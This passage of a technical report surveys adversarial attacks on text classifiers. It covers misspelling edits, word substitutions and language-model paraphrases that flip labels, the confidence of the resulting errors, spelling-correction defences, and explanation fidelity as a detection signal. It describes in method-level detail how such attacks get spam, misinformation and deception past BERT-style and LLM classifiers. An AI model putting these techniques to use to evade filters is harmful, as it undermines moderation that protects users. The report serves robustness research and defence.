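| awufl | aw, ##uf, ##l |

This split is invented, but real tokenizers can split misspelled words in a similar way. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, the tokenizer for a multilingual version of BERT keeps "doctor" as one token but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "##tro".

The classifier learned from many negative reviews what "awful" implies, but it doesn't use that word's embedding when the word is misspelt. Instead, it uses the embeddings of the pieces that the misspelling splits into, which it learned from other words. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "asssembly" splits into "ass", an ordinary word with an unrelated meaning, and "sembly", a token so rare that a model may have had little training on it.

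The network's layers then combine the pieces with the rest of the sentence. They may recover the intended word, especially if the model saw similar misspellings in training. If they don't, the logits depend on the other words and on whatever the model associates with the pieces.

Character noise changes the token sequence much more than word noise does. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured this by counting the token changes needed to turn a clean sequence into the noisy one and dividing by the clean length. At a noise level of 0.1, the result across five tokenizers was 0.09 to 0.11 for word noise and 0.66 to 0.86 for character noise. Part of this gap is probably because the noise level applies to characters in one case and words in the other. If a level of 0.1 means one character in ten, character noise damages about 41% of five-letter words, while word noise damages 10% of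 words. The rest of the gap comes from each damaged word turning into several tokens.

### Evidence removed and evidence added

A misspelling can change a prediction by removing evidence for the right label or by adding evidence for the wrong one. In the made-up figures used earlier, the full review has a logit gap of about 4 in favour of "negative". Deleting "awful" reduces the gap to 2.2 (a probability of 0.90), but the misspelt review has a gap of −3.5. Losing "awful" therefore accounts for only 1.8 of the 7.5-point change. The other 5.7 points must come from the fragments, either directly or through their effect on how the model reads "severely".

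Removal alone can produce a confident error when the text contains evidence for both labels. Suppose that in "The cast is charming but the film is awful", the word "awful" adds 6 to the gap, "charming" subtracts 3, and the other words add nothing. The classifier labels the review negative with a confidence of 0.95. If a misspelling reduces the contribution of "awful" to zero, the gap becomes −3, and the classifier labels the review positive, again with a confidence of 0.95. (Real transformers do not simply add up words in this way, but the arithmetic shows why losing evidence need not bring the confidence down to 0.5.)

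The clearest example of added evidence comes from older classifiers that recognise only the words in a fixed dictionary and replace any other word with the same "unknown" token. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DeepWordBug, reports that 70% of the unknown tokens in a collection of Enron emails occurred in spam. Misspelling any word in a legitimate email therefore made it look more like spam. The spam score of one email, a question about mapping a gas system, rose from 0.00 to 1.00 after the attack misspelt over half its words. Subword models split a misspelling into fragments instead of replacing it with one fixed token, so the bias is less uniform, but a fragment that is common in one class could have the same effect.

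An attribution method should give different scores under the two mechanisms. If the fragments add evidence, they should receive high scores, which would be odd for a string like "##uf". If the misspelling only removes evidence, the support for the wrong label comes from ordinary words such as "charming", much as it would in a genuine positive review. A detector that looks for strange attributions will find fewer of them in the second case.

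### Confidence when most of the words are gone

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that older neural networks often stayed confident as they lost evidence. The researchers repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They tested three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about a picture, and judging how one sentence relates to another. The inputs often shrank to one or two words. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to the word "did".

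Average confidence fell slightly on two of the tasks and rose on the third. People did much worse with the shortened inputs. On sentence pairs where the first sentence implied the second, their accuracy dropped from 76% to 28%. Feng and colleagues attributed the result to the models' training, which rewards confident answers on complete examples but never rewards low confidence on meaningless ones.

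They then trained the models further to spread their probabilities evenly over the possible answers on these shortened texts. Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed. The average length after reduction rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words for questions about a passage, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 for sentence pairs.

These experiments predate BERT, and the procedure chose which words to delete to best preserve the original prediction, so random deletion might lower confidence more. The predicted label also stayed the same, whereas an attack has to change it. Still, a model can lose nearly all the evidence a person would use and remain confident, which removes one reason to expect the confidence score to give a warning.

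### Success rates and confidence after an attack

DeepWordBug ranks the words of a text by their effect on the prediction and misspells the most important ones. Gao and colleagues tested it on the Enron emails against an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. Of the altered emails that fooled the classifier, 90% did so with a confidence above 0.9. In this experiment, the attack kept misspelling words after the label changed, until it had used all 30 character edits it was allowed, which pushed many emails far past the decision boundary. The bias of the unknown token may also have contributed. Enron is the extreme case. Across all eight datasets, Gao and colleagues report only that at least half the adversarial texts got a probability 0.2 or more above chance, which with four classes could be as low as 0.45.

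Later attacks need fewer edits. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues introduced Charmer in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). Charmer tests many single-character changes, keeps the one that most favours a wrong label, and repeats until the prediction changes. The table compares it with DeepWordBug on single-sentence film reviews from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and news texts from AG's News, which has four topics. The researchers used a faster and somewhat weaker version of Charmer on Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

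| Classifier and task | DeepWordBug: success | Mean edits | Charmer: success | Mean edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 81% | 3.7 | 100% | 1.5 |
| BERT, news topics | 61% | 11.8 | 99% | 3.7 |
| Llama 2-Chat, film reviews | 51% | 5.2 | 95% | 2.6 |

A single edit was enough to change BERT's label on 64% of the film reviews it had classified correctly. Some of these changes may not be errors, because an edit can produce a different word. For example, adding one letter turns "awful" into "lawful", and a reader might no longer call the review negative.

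In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. With this requirement, the success rate of an earlier misspelling attack by Pruthi and colleagues against BERT fell from 36.0% to 27.3% on SST-2, from 11.5% to 9.1% on Yelp reviews and from 11.1% to 7.4% on AG's News. The attack kept between two thirds and four fifths of its successes, and the average number of queries hardly changed. TextBugger, which Yin and colleagues also class as a character-level attack, met the same requirement on 63% of the SST-2 sentences, 81% of the Yelp reviews and 45% of the news texts.

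A confidence threshold was also less effective against high-confidence adversarial texts. When Yin and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of benign SST-2 texts, it caught 53% of the ordinary adversarial texts from Pruthi's attack but only 31% of the high-confidence ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 adversarial texts, but the drop was similar for TextBugger, from 72% to 35%.

Success rates depend heavily on the experimental settings. Yin and colleagues got 36% from Pruthi's attack, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues got 91% on the same dataset with a BERT model from the same public collection, most likely because they allowed more edits. Success rates also depend on the task. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) ran DeepWordBug on four misinformation tasks and recorded how often it changed BERT's decision. The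 second column of figures covers only attempts to pass off unreliable texts as credible, which is what a real attacker would usually want.

| Task | All texts | Unreliable texts only |
|---|---|---|
| Biased news articles | 29% | 20% |
| Propaganda sentences | 36% | 64% |
| Fact checking | 53% | 27% |
| Rumour threads | 23% | 56% |

Przybyła and colleagues suggest that rumour threads are hard to attack because they contain many posts, each with its own clue to credibility, so an attack has to damage several clues. The second column shows that this protection is uneven, since an attacker who wants a rumour to look credible succeeds more than half the time.

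### Random noise and edits chosen by search

A classifier that handles accidental typos well may still fail when an attacker chooses which words to misspell. With up to 30 edits per text, the best version of DeepWordBug reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 68% of its original value on average, while misspelling random words reduced it by 7%. The average may exaggerate the difference. News texts contained only about 41 words, so 30 random misspellings should have changed many of the important words too, yet accuracy hardly fell. Yelp reviews, with about 130 words each, give a fairer comparison. Random misspellings lowered accuracy on them from 95.9% to 95.4%, while DeepWordBug lowered it to 34.5%.

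The Enron emails were an exception, since random misspellings alone lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%. This is plausibly because the unknown token was associated with spam. If any misspelling counts as evidence of spam, an attacker does not need to find the important words in a legitimate email.

The same association may make spam harder to disguise. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognize spam text messages. The model correctly classified 98.75% of unaltered test messages. They then edited a few spam messages in a fixed sequence, replacing some letters with digits, adding spaces and appending a harmless phrase. No message's classification changed from spam to non-spam, and most kept a high spam probability throughout.

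This result suggests that not every odd spelling will fool a transformer. It provides little evidence about attacks that search for effective edits, because Hummel and colleagues deliberately did not adjust the edits to the classifier's responses. They also caution that the messages were few and short.

One message in their experiment still shows how far a few character edits can move a prediction. DistilBERT gave the original spam message a spam probability near 0, and the character substitutions raised that probability to near 1. The edits corrected an error in this case, but an attacker needs the same kind of jump from one confident answer to the opposite one.

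### Larger models and models that read characters or bytes

Large language models seem better at recovering misspelt words. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier tests in which GPT-4 was the most resilient model and came close to human readers. This may be partly because some models can handle unfamiliar token splits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on correctly spelt text cut into single characters. Models with only general pretraining could not continue it coherently, but versions trained to follow instructions could.

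An unusual split of a correct word is an easier problem than a misspelling. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) separates the two by comparing "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg", with "young" cut into "y" and "oung", which keeps all the right letters in order. Charmer's character edits changed the label that Llama 2-Chat, a model trained to follow instructions, gave to 95% of the film reviews it had classified correctly. That model dates from 2023, so the rate may not hold for newer ones. The decision models in Delaunay's audit are newer, but the typos there were random.

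Models that read smaller units avoid some of the fragmentation. In tests for *KOMBO* (2026), a method of representing Korean text, researchers raised the rate of random typos in steps from 0 to 40%. Models that read subwords were highly vulnerable, while the performance of those that read characters, or the individual letters within Korean syllables, declined gradually. Attackers can still fool such models by searching for the most damaging edits. When Gao and colleagues attacked an English classifier that reads characters, chosen edits reduced its accuracy by nearly half on average, compared with 11% for random ones. In one news text, blanking out one letter each in "could" and "reform" changed the label from world news to science and technology, with a confidence of 0.81.

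*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes a method that computes each token's embedding from its bytes, so that tokens with similar spellings start with similar representations. The researchers compared it with ordinary embeddings in a small language model, using 110 pairs of clean and misspelt prompts. Both versions used the same tokenizer, so a typo split a word into the same pieces in each. On some prompts, the typo changed the ordinary version's prediction but not the byte-based version's. Both failed badly on a few severe typos.

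Training on noisy text is another option. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, a measure of how much character noise disturbs a model fell from 0.30 to 0.17 after this training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT against Charmer's single-character edits, which reduced the attack's one-edit success rate from 64% to 20%. But accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 92.4% to 87.2%, and TextFooler's word substitutions still succeeded 95% of the time.

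### Spelling correction and character normalization

If a program corrects "awufl" to "awful" before the classifier reads it, the classifier regains the original token and the evidence it provides. Gao and colleagues tried this by running an ordinary autocorrection program on news texts that DeepWordBug had altered. Their classifier was 88.5% accurate on the unaltered texts.

| Change to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after correction |
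|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Correction works best when the misspelling still contains all the original letters. It fails more often as the attack removes more information about the intended word. A corrector that checks each word against a dictionary will also miss edits that produce a real word, such as "lawful".

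Specialized defences do better, but only when the attacker's edits are restricted. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a learned spelling corrector and a "robust encoding", which groups similar words so that the classifier treats them alike. In earlier tests of these defences, the attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, alter words of fewer than four letters, edit a word twice or use anything but lowercase English letters. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded on 70% of film reviews with the corrector and on 1% with the robust encoding. Without the rules, it succeeded on every review with either defence. Lifting only the rule about lowercase English letters raised its success rate against the robust encoding to 98%.

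These defences also reduce accuracy on unaltered text. The classifier was right on 92.4% of unaltered reviews without a defence, 88.5% with the corrector and 83.9% with the robust encoding. A service that receives few attacks could therefore make more errors overall with a defence than without one.

Cleaning up the text can also remove useful evidence. Hummel and colleagues repeated their experiment, this time normalizing the characters before classification. The spam probability of the message that the substitutions had exposed fell back to near 0, and the classifier missed it again.

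## How word substitutions and paraphrases cause confident errors

Rewording a text doesn't introduce misspellings that a tokenizer would split into odd fragments or a spelling corrector could fix. For example, every word of "This was a truly dreadful movie" is ordinary English. If a classifier labels this review positive with a confidence of 0.97, the error comes from what it learned about ordinary words.

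### Learned shortcuts

Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that tends to occur with a label, even if the feature has nothing to do with what the label means. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, shows how shortcuts lead to confident errors. If the training set has as many negative reviews as positive ones, naive Bayes gives each word *w* the weight

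$$s_w = \ln \frac{P(w \mid \text{negative})}{P(w \mid \text{positive})}$$

and adds up the weights to get the logit gap in favour of "negative". Suppose that "dreadful" is 1.65 times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, which gives it a weight of 0.5. "Truly" is 12 times as common in positive reviews, where people write "truly moving", so its weight is −2.5. "Movie" is 4.5 times as common in positive reviews and gets −1.5. If the other words have no weight, the gap is −3.5, and the classifier labels the review positive with a confidence of 0.97.

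A transformer processes "truly" together with "dreadful" and would probably classify this sentence correctly. But it also learns from any correlations in the training data, including those between labels and writing style. Each style cue can have a tiny effect, but these effects add up. In a 100-word text, 35 words that each shift the gap by −0.1 have the same total effect as the three words above. An accurate attribution would then show small scores on many ordinary words, as it might for a correct prediction.

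*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of news articles in which journalists judged whole websites, and every article inherited its site's label. A classifier can do well on such data by recognizing a site's writing style, regardless of what a given article says.

### Style cues in a lie detector

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, give unusually direct evidence that style can drive predictions. They trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to distinguish accounts of real events from invented ones. It was right on 78% of test accounts from the collection it was trained on, but on only 51% to 59% in four other collections, which included fake opinions and court testimony. Much of what it had learned was therefore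 specific to the first collection.

The researchers then took accounts that ModernBERT had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8. Llama 3.3, a language model, reworded each account once. The researchers instructed it to keep the meaning and did not mention lying. In a separate test, Llama and human volunteers each had up to ten attempts to change the label, and saw the classifier's answer and confidence after every attempt.

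| Rewording | Lies labelled truthful | True accounts labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, one plain rewording | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama, first attempt to change the label | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |

Plain rewording lowered the probability of the correct label by 32 percentage points for lies and by 1 point for true accounts. Some decline was to be expected because the researchers had picked accounts on which the classifier was unusually confident. But they selected both groups this way, so the selection cannot easily explain why the decline was so much larger for lies.

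Llama's writing style seems to explain this. Whether it was trying to make an account look true or false, its versions had more sensory detail, fewer words about thinking and more complex sentences than the originals. Psychologists associate the first two features with accounts of real events, and the classifier apparently did too. People moved these features in opposite directions depending on their goal, which is why they could also make true accounts look deceptive. In one case, the classifier labelled an invented story about breakfast with a niece deceptive with a confidence of 0.84. After a volunteer retold the same events in a plainer, chattier way, the classifier labelled the story truthful with a confidence of 0.78.

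Pfründer and colleagues attacked only one classifier, so they could not tell whether the volunteers had used real signs of lying or quirks of that classifier. The result for plain rewording is perhaps the most troubling for someone relying on the classifier, because a person who asks a language model to tidy up a statement may change the label without intending to. Such a text is benign in this report's sense, but it causes the same error as an attack.

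### Word substitutions

The best-known word-level attacks date from around 2020. TextFooler uses only synonyms that keep the part of speech and roughly preserve the meaning of the text. BERT-Attack chooses replacements from BERT's predictions of words that fit the surrounding sentence. The result is often more fluent, but the replacement may not be a synonym. For example, "underrated" fits at least as well as "awful" in "The film was severely ___", but it turns the complaint into praise.

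Newer attacks of this kind mostly search more thoroughly. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, combine many candidate substitutions and keep the most promising. In the best case, their attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, which works much like BERT-Attack, cut it to 27.6%. But their attack also changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, chose substitutes by context, and did not limit how much the meaning could change. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from reviews whose correct label had changed.

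### Rewording by language models

Substitution attacks test words one at a time, which takes many queries on a long text. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, which uses a language model to reword whole phrases and sentences. The researchers estimated that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts per user per day, and allowed each attack 50 queries in their main test. One version of TREPAT submits entire rewordings, while the other breaks them into small changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. The table shows how often each attack changed BERT's label on four tasks.

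| Task | Average length | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, entire rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 words | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Fact checking | 41 words | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumour threads | 320 words | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Biased news articles | 709 words | 0% | 19% | 30% |

BERT-Attack used up its 50 queries before it succeeded on any news article. TREPAT's lead depends on this query limit, because a substitution attack designed for unlimited access overtook it when 250 queries were allowed. TREPAT's full rewordings succeeded more often than its small changes but were less similar to the original. On propaganda sentences, the full rewordings had an average similarity score of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for the small changes.

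The most effective rewordings made news and encyclopaedia text more informal and social media posts more formal. The advantage was modest. On news articles, informal rewording scored 0.178 on a combined measure of success and similarity, compared with 0.142 for neutral rewording. Similarity of meaning was almost the same for both, so the gain did not come from distorting the text more. The gain would make sense if the classifiers had partly learned to recognize the usual style of each class.

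Rewording also works against systems that consult evidence. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four fact-checking systems that search for relevant documents before judging a claim. The attacker could query a system up to ten times per claim and saw only its true-or-false verdict. Rewording succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against systems built on modern language models, and on 97% against an older system that finds evidence by matching words. Word-level and character-level attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the modern systems, though they had to use stand-in models because they need probabilities that the systems didn't reveal.

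Shortcuts in a classifier cause only some of these errors. A reworded claim may also lead the search to the wrong documents, so that a sound judgment rests on irrelevant evidence. Style still seems to matter, since a defence aimed at complicated sentences and hedging reduced the attacks' success rate by up to 65%.

Large language models used as classifiers are vulnerable too. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reword texts that it had classified correctly, with up to eight rounds of feedback. Their stronger attack changed the label on about half the spam messages in two collections, 65% of false political claims, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hateful posts. An earlier attack that used a language model to add typos, substitute synonyms or paraphrase without such guidance changed at most 1.2% of labels on the same tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024,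 so current models may do better.

### How confident the errors are

Few studies report a classifier's confidence after a successful paraphrase attack. TREPAT stops as soon as the label changes, and its published results include success rates and similarity scores but not the classifier's final confidence. In the experiments by Bethany and colleagues and by Sultana and colleagues, the attackers had access only to labels.

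Classifiers appear to make these errors with moderate confidence, though few figures are available. Ahmed and colleagues report a mean confidence of 50.5% across the successful attacks on their three-class Bangla sentiment classifier. Stopping early does not fully explain this low figure, because two of their three attacks made only one rewording per text. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have withheld most of these errors but also many correct predictions, since the classifier's mean confidence before the attack was only 77% on texts where the attacks failed.

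According to the published averages, Llama's best rewordings of lies lowered the lie detector's probability of "deceptive" by 60 points, from a starting point between 80% and 100%. The average probability of "truthful" therefore ended at roughly 60% to 80%, including the few failed attempts. This is well past the decision boundary, but most of these errors probably fell short of 90%. The attack here stopped as soon as the label changed, and nobody has shown how much further it could have gone.

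The evidence is better for word substitutions. Yin and colleagues also ran their high-confidence test, which requires a probability of at least 0.9 for the wrong label, on TextFooler and BAE. They again used a confidence threshold that flags 10% of benign texts. The table shows the share of adversarial texts this threshold caught.

| Attack and dataset | Ordinary attack | High-confidence attack |
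|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, SST-2 film reviews | 64% | 31% |
| TextFooler, Yelp reviews | 74% | 66% |
| TextFooler, AG's News | 95% | 82% |
| BAE, SST-2 film reviews | 45% | 13% |
| BAE, Yelp reviews | 68% | 69% |
| BAE, AG's News | 96% | 79% |

On film reviews, the threshold flagged 13% of BAE's high-confidence texts, hardly more than the 10% of benign texts. It remained useful on news topics, presumably because the classifier's confidence on benign news is so close to 1 that even 0.9 is unusually low.

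Raising the model's confidence in its wrong predictions only slightly reduced how well the altered texts kept their original meaning. People rated this on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.96 to 3.90 on film reviews and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp. These averages cover TextFooler, BAE and a misspelling attack, with 50 texts from each. If paraphrases behave similarly, an attacker who can read the model's probabilities could also push its confidence on paraphrased texts above 0.9, but this has not been measured.

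### When the rewording changes the right answer

Yin and colleagues give an example in which BAE changed "Most new movies have a bright sheen" to "Most new movies have a bad sheen". The classifier correctly switched its prediction from positive to negative, but the benchmark still counts the text as a successful attack.

Researchers usually try to exclude such cases with a similarity score, which compares numerical representations of the two texts. A shared task run by Przybyła, Wu and colleagues shows how badly this can fail. Six teams attacked the same fact-checking classifier, a version of the transformer RoBERTa trained to resist attacks. Human judges examined 100 successful texts from each team. The last column multiplies the success rate by the share of texts judged to keep their meaning, which gives a rough rate of valid success.

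| Method | Changed the label | Similarity score | Kept the meaning | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| Word and character replacement | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| Character edits and split words | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Word substitution, team Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| Word substitution, team OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
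| Word substitution and deletion | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

The attack in the last row, built by Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), had the second-highest similarity score but the lowest human rating. The judges found that 63% of its texts had changed their meaning and 30% made no sense. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model proposed words that fitted the sentence but not the original meaning, including antonyms, and that deleting words produced much of the nonsense.

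Fact checking is an especially strict test because changing one year or name makes a different claim. Human ratings of altered reviews were much better, at around 4 out of 5. The judges in the shared task also disagreed fairly often, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 before a third person settled the conflicts. Neither point nearly explains the gap between 99% and 7%.

Sentence-level rewording can also change a text's meaning. *AtomEval* (2026) re-examined attacks that rewrite claims to fool fact-checking systems, and counted a success only if the rewrite still made the same claim. For most types of attack, this success rate was far below the raw one, and the stricter count changed which attacks looked strongest. Filtering by similarity or fluency removed some poor texts but usually left a rate much closer to the raw one. Sultana and colleagues found a related fault in their own results.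 When they used Llama-3-70B as both writer and judge, many of the successful spam messages from their simpler attack were short fragments of the originals, yet the model had scored them as highly similar.

Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack. Where they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. In one sentence, TREPAT replaced "verified facts" with "confirmed data", while BERT-Attack changed the newspaper name "Guardian" to "forward". These comparisons show that TREPAT distorts texts less than its competitors do, but a text that keeps the meaning better than a competitor's can still change it enough to be invalid.

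A paraphrase that keeps the meaning can still change the correct label, because some labels depend on the wording. In the propaganda dataset, annotators marked techniques such as name-calling, so replacing an insult with a neutral description can keep every fact and still remove the propaganda. Przybyła and colleagues note that language models often replace crude or sensitive expressions with euphemisms, so this is a practical risk. The 97% success rate on hateful posts may likewise include posts softened so much that they are no longer hateful. Rewrites of lies are easier to judge. They are valid as long as they tell the same story, because an invented event is false in any wording.

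Pfründer and colleagues checked this by asking 349 people whether each account followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's versions were rated as highly as the originals. The human volunteers' versions were rated lower, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated. The test is fairly lenient, because a rewrite can pass even if it loses or alters details that aren't in the summary.

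For sentiment, people can relabel the altered texts. In *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack that needs only a model's predicted labels and few queries, ten volunteers relabeled 50 texts per attack from each of two sets of film reviews. Their labels matched the original ones more often for LBA than for four competing attacks.

Invalid texts also distort the measured performance of detectors. If an attack makes a positive review truly negative, a detector is right to let it through, but a benchmark counts this as a miss. Yin and colleagues had people check film reviews altered by the BAE attack to see how this affected their own detector, ADDMU. They judged that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the texts ADDMU had missed and 13.6% of those it had caught. ADDMU's measured detection rate on these reviews was 45.9%. If the texts they checked are representative, about 39% of the attacks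 were invalid, and ADDMU caught about 65% of the valid ones.

Nonsensical texts can bias the result in the other direction. A detector may flag them because they are garbled, which would raise its score without making it better at catching fluent paraphrases.

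## Explanation fidelity and what low fidelity shows

A classifier's confidence can stay high on both misspelt and reworded texts, so a detector could look at the attribution instead. Fidelity measures how well the attribution matches the classifier's behaviour when words are removed or kept. Computing it doesn't require the correct label, so a service could check every incoming text for unusually low fidelity.

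### Measuring fidelity

Two common measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020 and that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) summarizes. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after one removes the words that the attribution ranks highest. Sufficiency is the fall after one keeps only those words. A faithful attribution has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. With $\hat y$ for the predicted class, $x_{\setminus 1:k}$ for the text without its top *k* words and $x_{1:k}$ for those words alone,

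$$\mathrm{Comp} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big[p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\setminus 1:k})\big], \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big[p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{1:k})\big].$$

The set *K* contains the numbers of words to try. Delaunay uses five shares of the text, from 1% to 50%. One and two words are enough for the running example. The table extends the made-up probabilities used earlier.

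| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The film was severely awful | 0.98 |
| The film was severely | 0.90 |
| The film was | 0.50 |
| awful | 0.93 |
| severely awful | 0.97 |

Suppose an attribution ranks "awful" first and "severely" second. Removing "awful" lowers the probability by 0.08 and removing both words lowers it by 0.48, so comprehensiveness, the average drop, is 0.28. Keeping only "awful" lowers the probability by 0.05 and keeping only the two words lowers it by 0.01, so sufficiency, again the average, is 0.03. A bad attribution might instead rank "film" and "was" highest. If removing either or both of them lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97, comprehensiveness is 0.01. If keeping only one or both of them lowers it to 0.50, sufficiency is 0.48.

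A deletion curve avoids choosing *K*. It plots the probability as words are removed one at a time, most important first, and a smaller area under the curve indicates a better ranking. The good ranking gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and then 0.50 until no words remain, for an area of 0.63. The bad ranking leaves the two informative words until last and has an area of 0.92.

LIME and KernelSHAP also allow a different kind of measure, because both fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs on many shortened versions of the text. The weighted *R*² measures how well this local surrogate fits. With *v(z)* for the classifier's output on version *z*, *g(z)* for the surrogate's estimate, *π(z)* for the version's weight and $\bar v$ for the weighted mean output,

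$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(v(z) - g(z)\big)^2}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(v(z) - \bar v\big)^2}.$$

An *R*² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the mean. In the running example, the probability is 0.98 with both informative words, 0.95 with only "awful", 0.90 with only "severely" and 0.50 with neither. The best linear model, with all four cases weighted equally, misses each value by about 0.09, which gives an *R*² of 0.77. It estimates 1.07 for the full review, an impossible probability, because it cannot represent the overlap between the two words' effects.

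*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates two ideas of faithfulness, one based on approximating the model and the other on how its output changes under perturbation. An attribution can be faithful in one sense but not the other. Leave-one-out and SHAP both rank "awful" above "severely", so they have the same comprehensiveness. But the leave-one-out scores, 0.08 and 0.03, imply that a review without either word would have a probability of 0.87, when the true figure is 0.50.

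### From low fidelity to a wrong prediction

Low fidelity does not by itself show that a prediction is wrong, because fidelity is a property of the explanation, which can be faithful for a wrong prediction or poor for a correct one. People who treat low fidelity as an alarm assume that an attribution method usually describes the classifier well. When it describes one prediction badly, they infer that the classifier handled that text in an unusual way and that the prediction deserves less trust.

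An attack can even raise fidelity. In the running example, the classifier labels "The film was severely awufl" positive with a confidence of 0.97. Deleting "awufl", the word with the highest attribution, lowers the probability of the positive class to 0.10, so the attribution correctly identifies the word that caused the error. The drop is 0.87, compared with 0.08 when the top word is deleted from the original review.

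Delaunay's audit contains a real case of a right prediction with a poor explanation. An emergency note described a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, both signs of a stroke. One decision model correctly predicted, with a probability of 0.987, that he needed immediate care. The signs overlapped so much that removing any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01. The five words that leave-one-out ranked highest included "glasses", from a sentence about reading glasses, and "insistence", from one about a relative insisting on an ambulance.

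Some attacks should lower fidelity. In the earlier example of "The cast is charming but the film is awful", the word "awful" adds 6 to the logit gap in favour of "negative" and "charming" subtracts 3. Removing "awful" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.05, a fall of 0.90. If a misspelling reduces the contribution of "awful" to zero, the classifier labels the review positive with a confidence of 0.95. Removing "charming", now the top word, lowers that confidence to 0.50, a fall of 0.45. So manipulation can raise or lower fidelity, depending on whether it adds evidence for the wrong label or removes evidence for the right one.

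Low fidelity is also common on ordinary text. For yes-or-no questions about sentence pairs, Delaunay found a median weighted *R*² of 0.028, although the seven decision models answered 91% to 97% of them correctly. Any alarm threshold above that median would flag at least half the texts, and most of the flagged answers would be right.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, report similarly low values for three transformers on film reviews. Masking the five words with the largest SHAP scores lowered the mean probability of the predicted class by 0.002 to 0.025. Swapping about a fifth of the words for synonyms changed these averages by at most about 0.005. The figures are uncertain because the paper also describes its fidelity score as a correlation between SHAP sums and logits,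 which is a different quantity. Sakib and colleagues also ranked words by absolute score, so the five masked words could include some that opposed the prediction, and removing those would offset the fall.

Some evidence for the link comes from outside text. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (2021) presents a system that uses logical descriptions, such as "contains a hydrogen atom", to explain how molecules are classified. Fidelity was significantly lower for the 55 wrong classifications than for the 745 right ones, but the researchers doubted that this difference was enough to identify a particular error.

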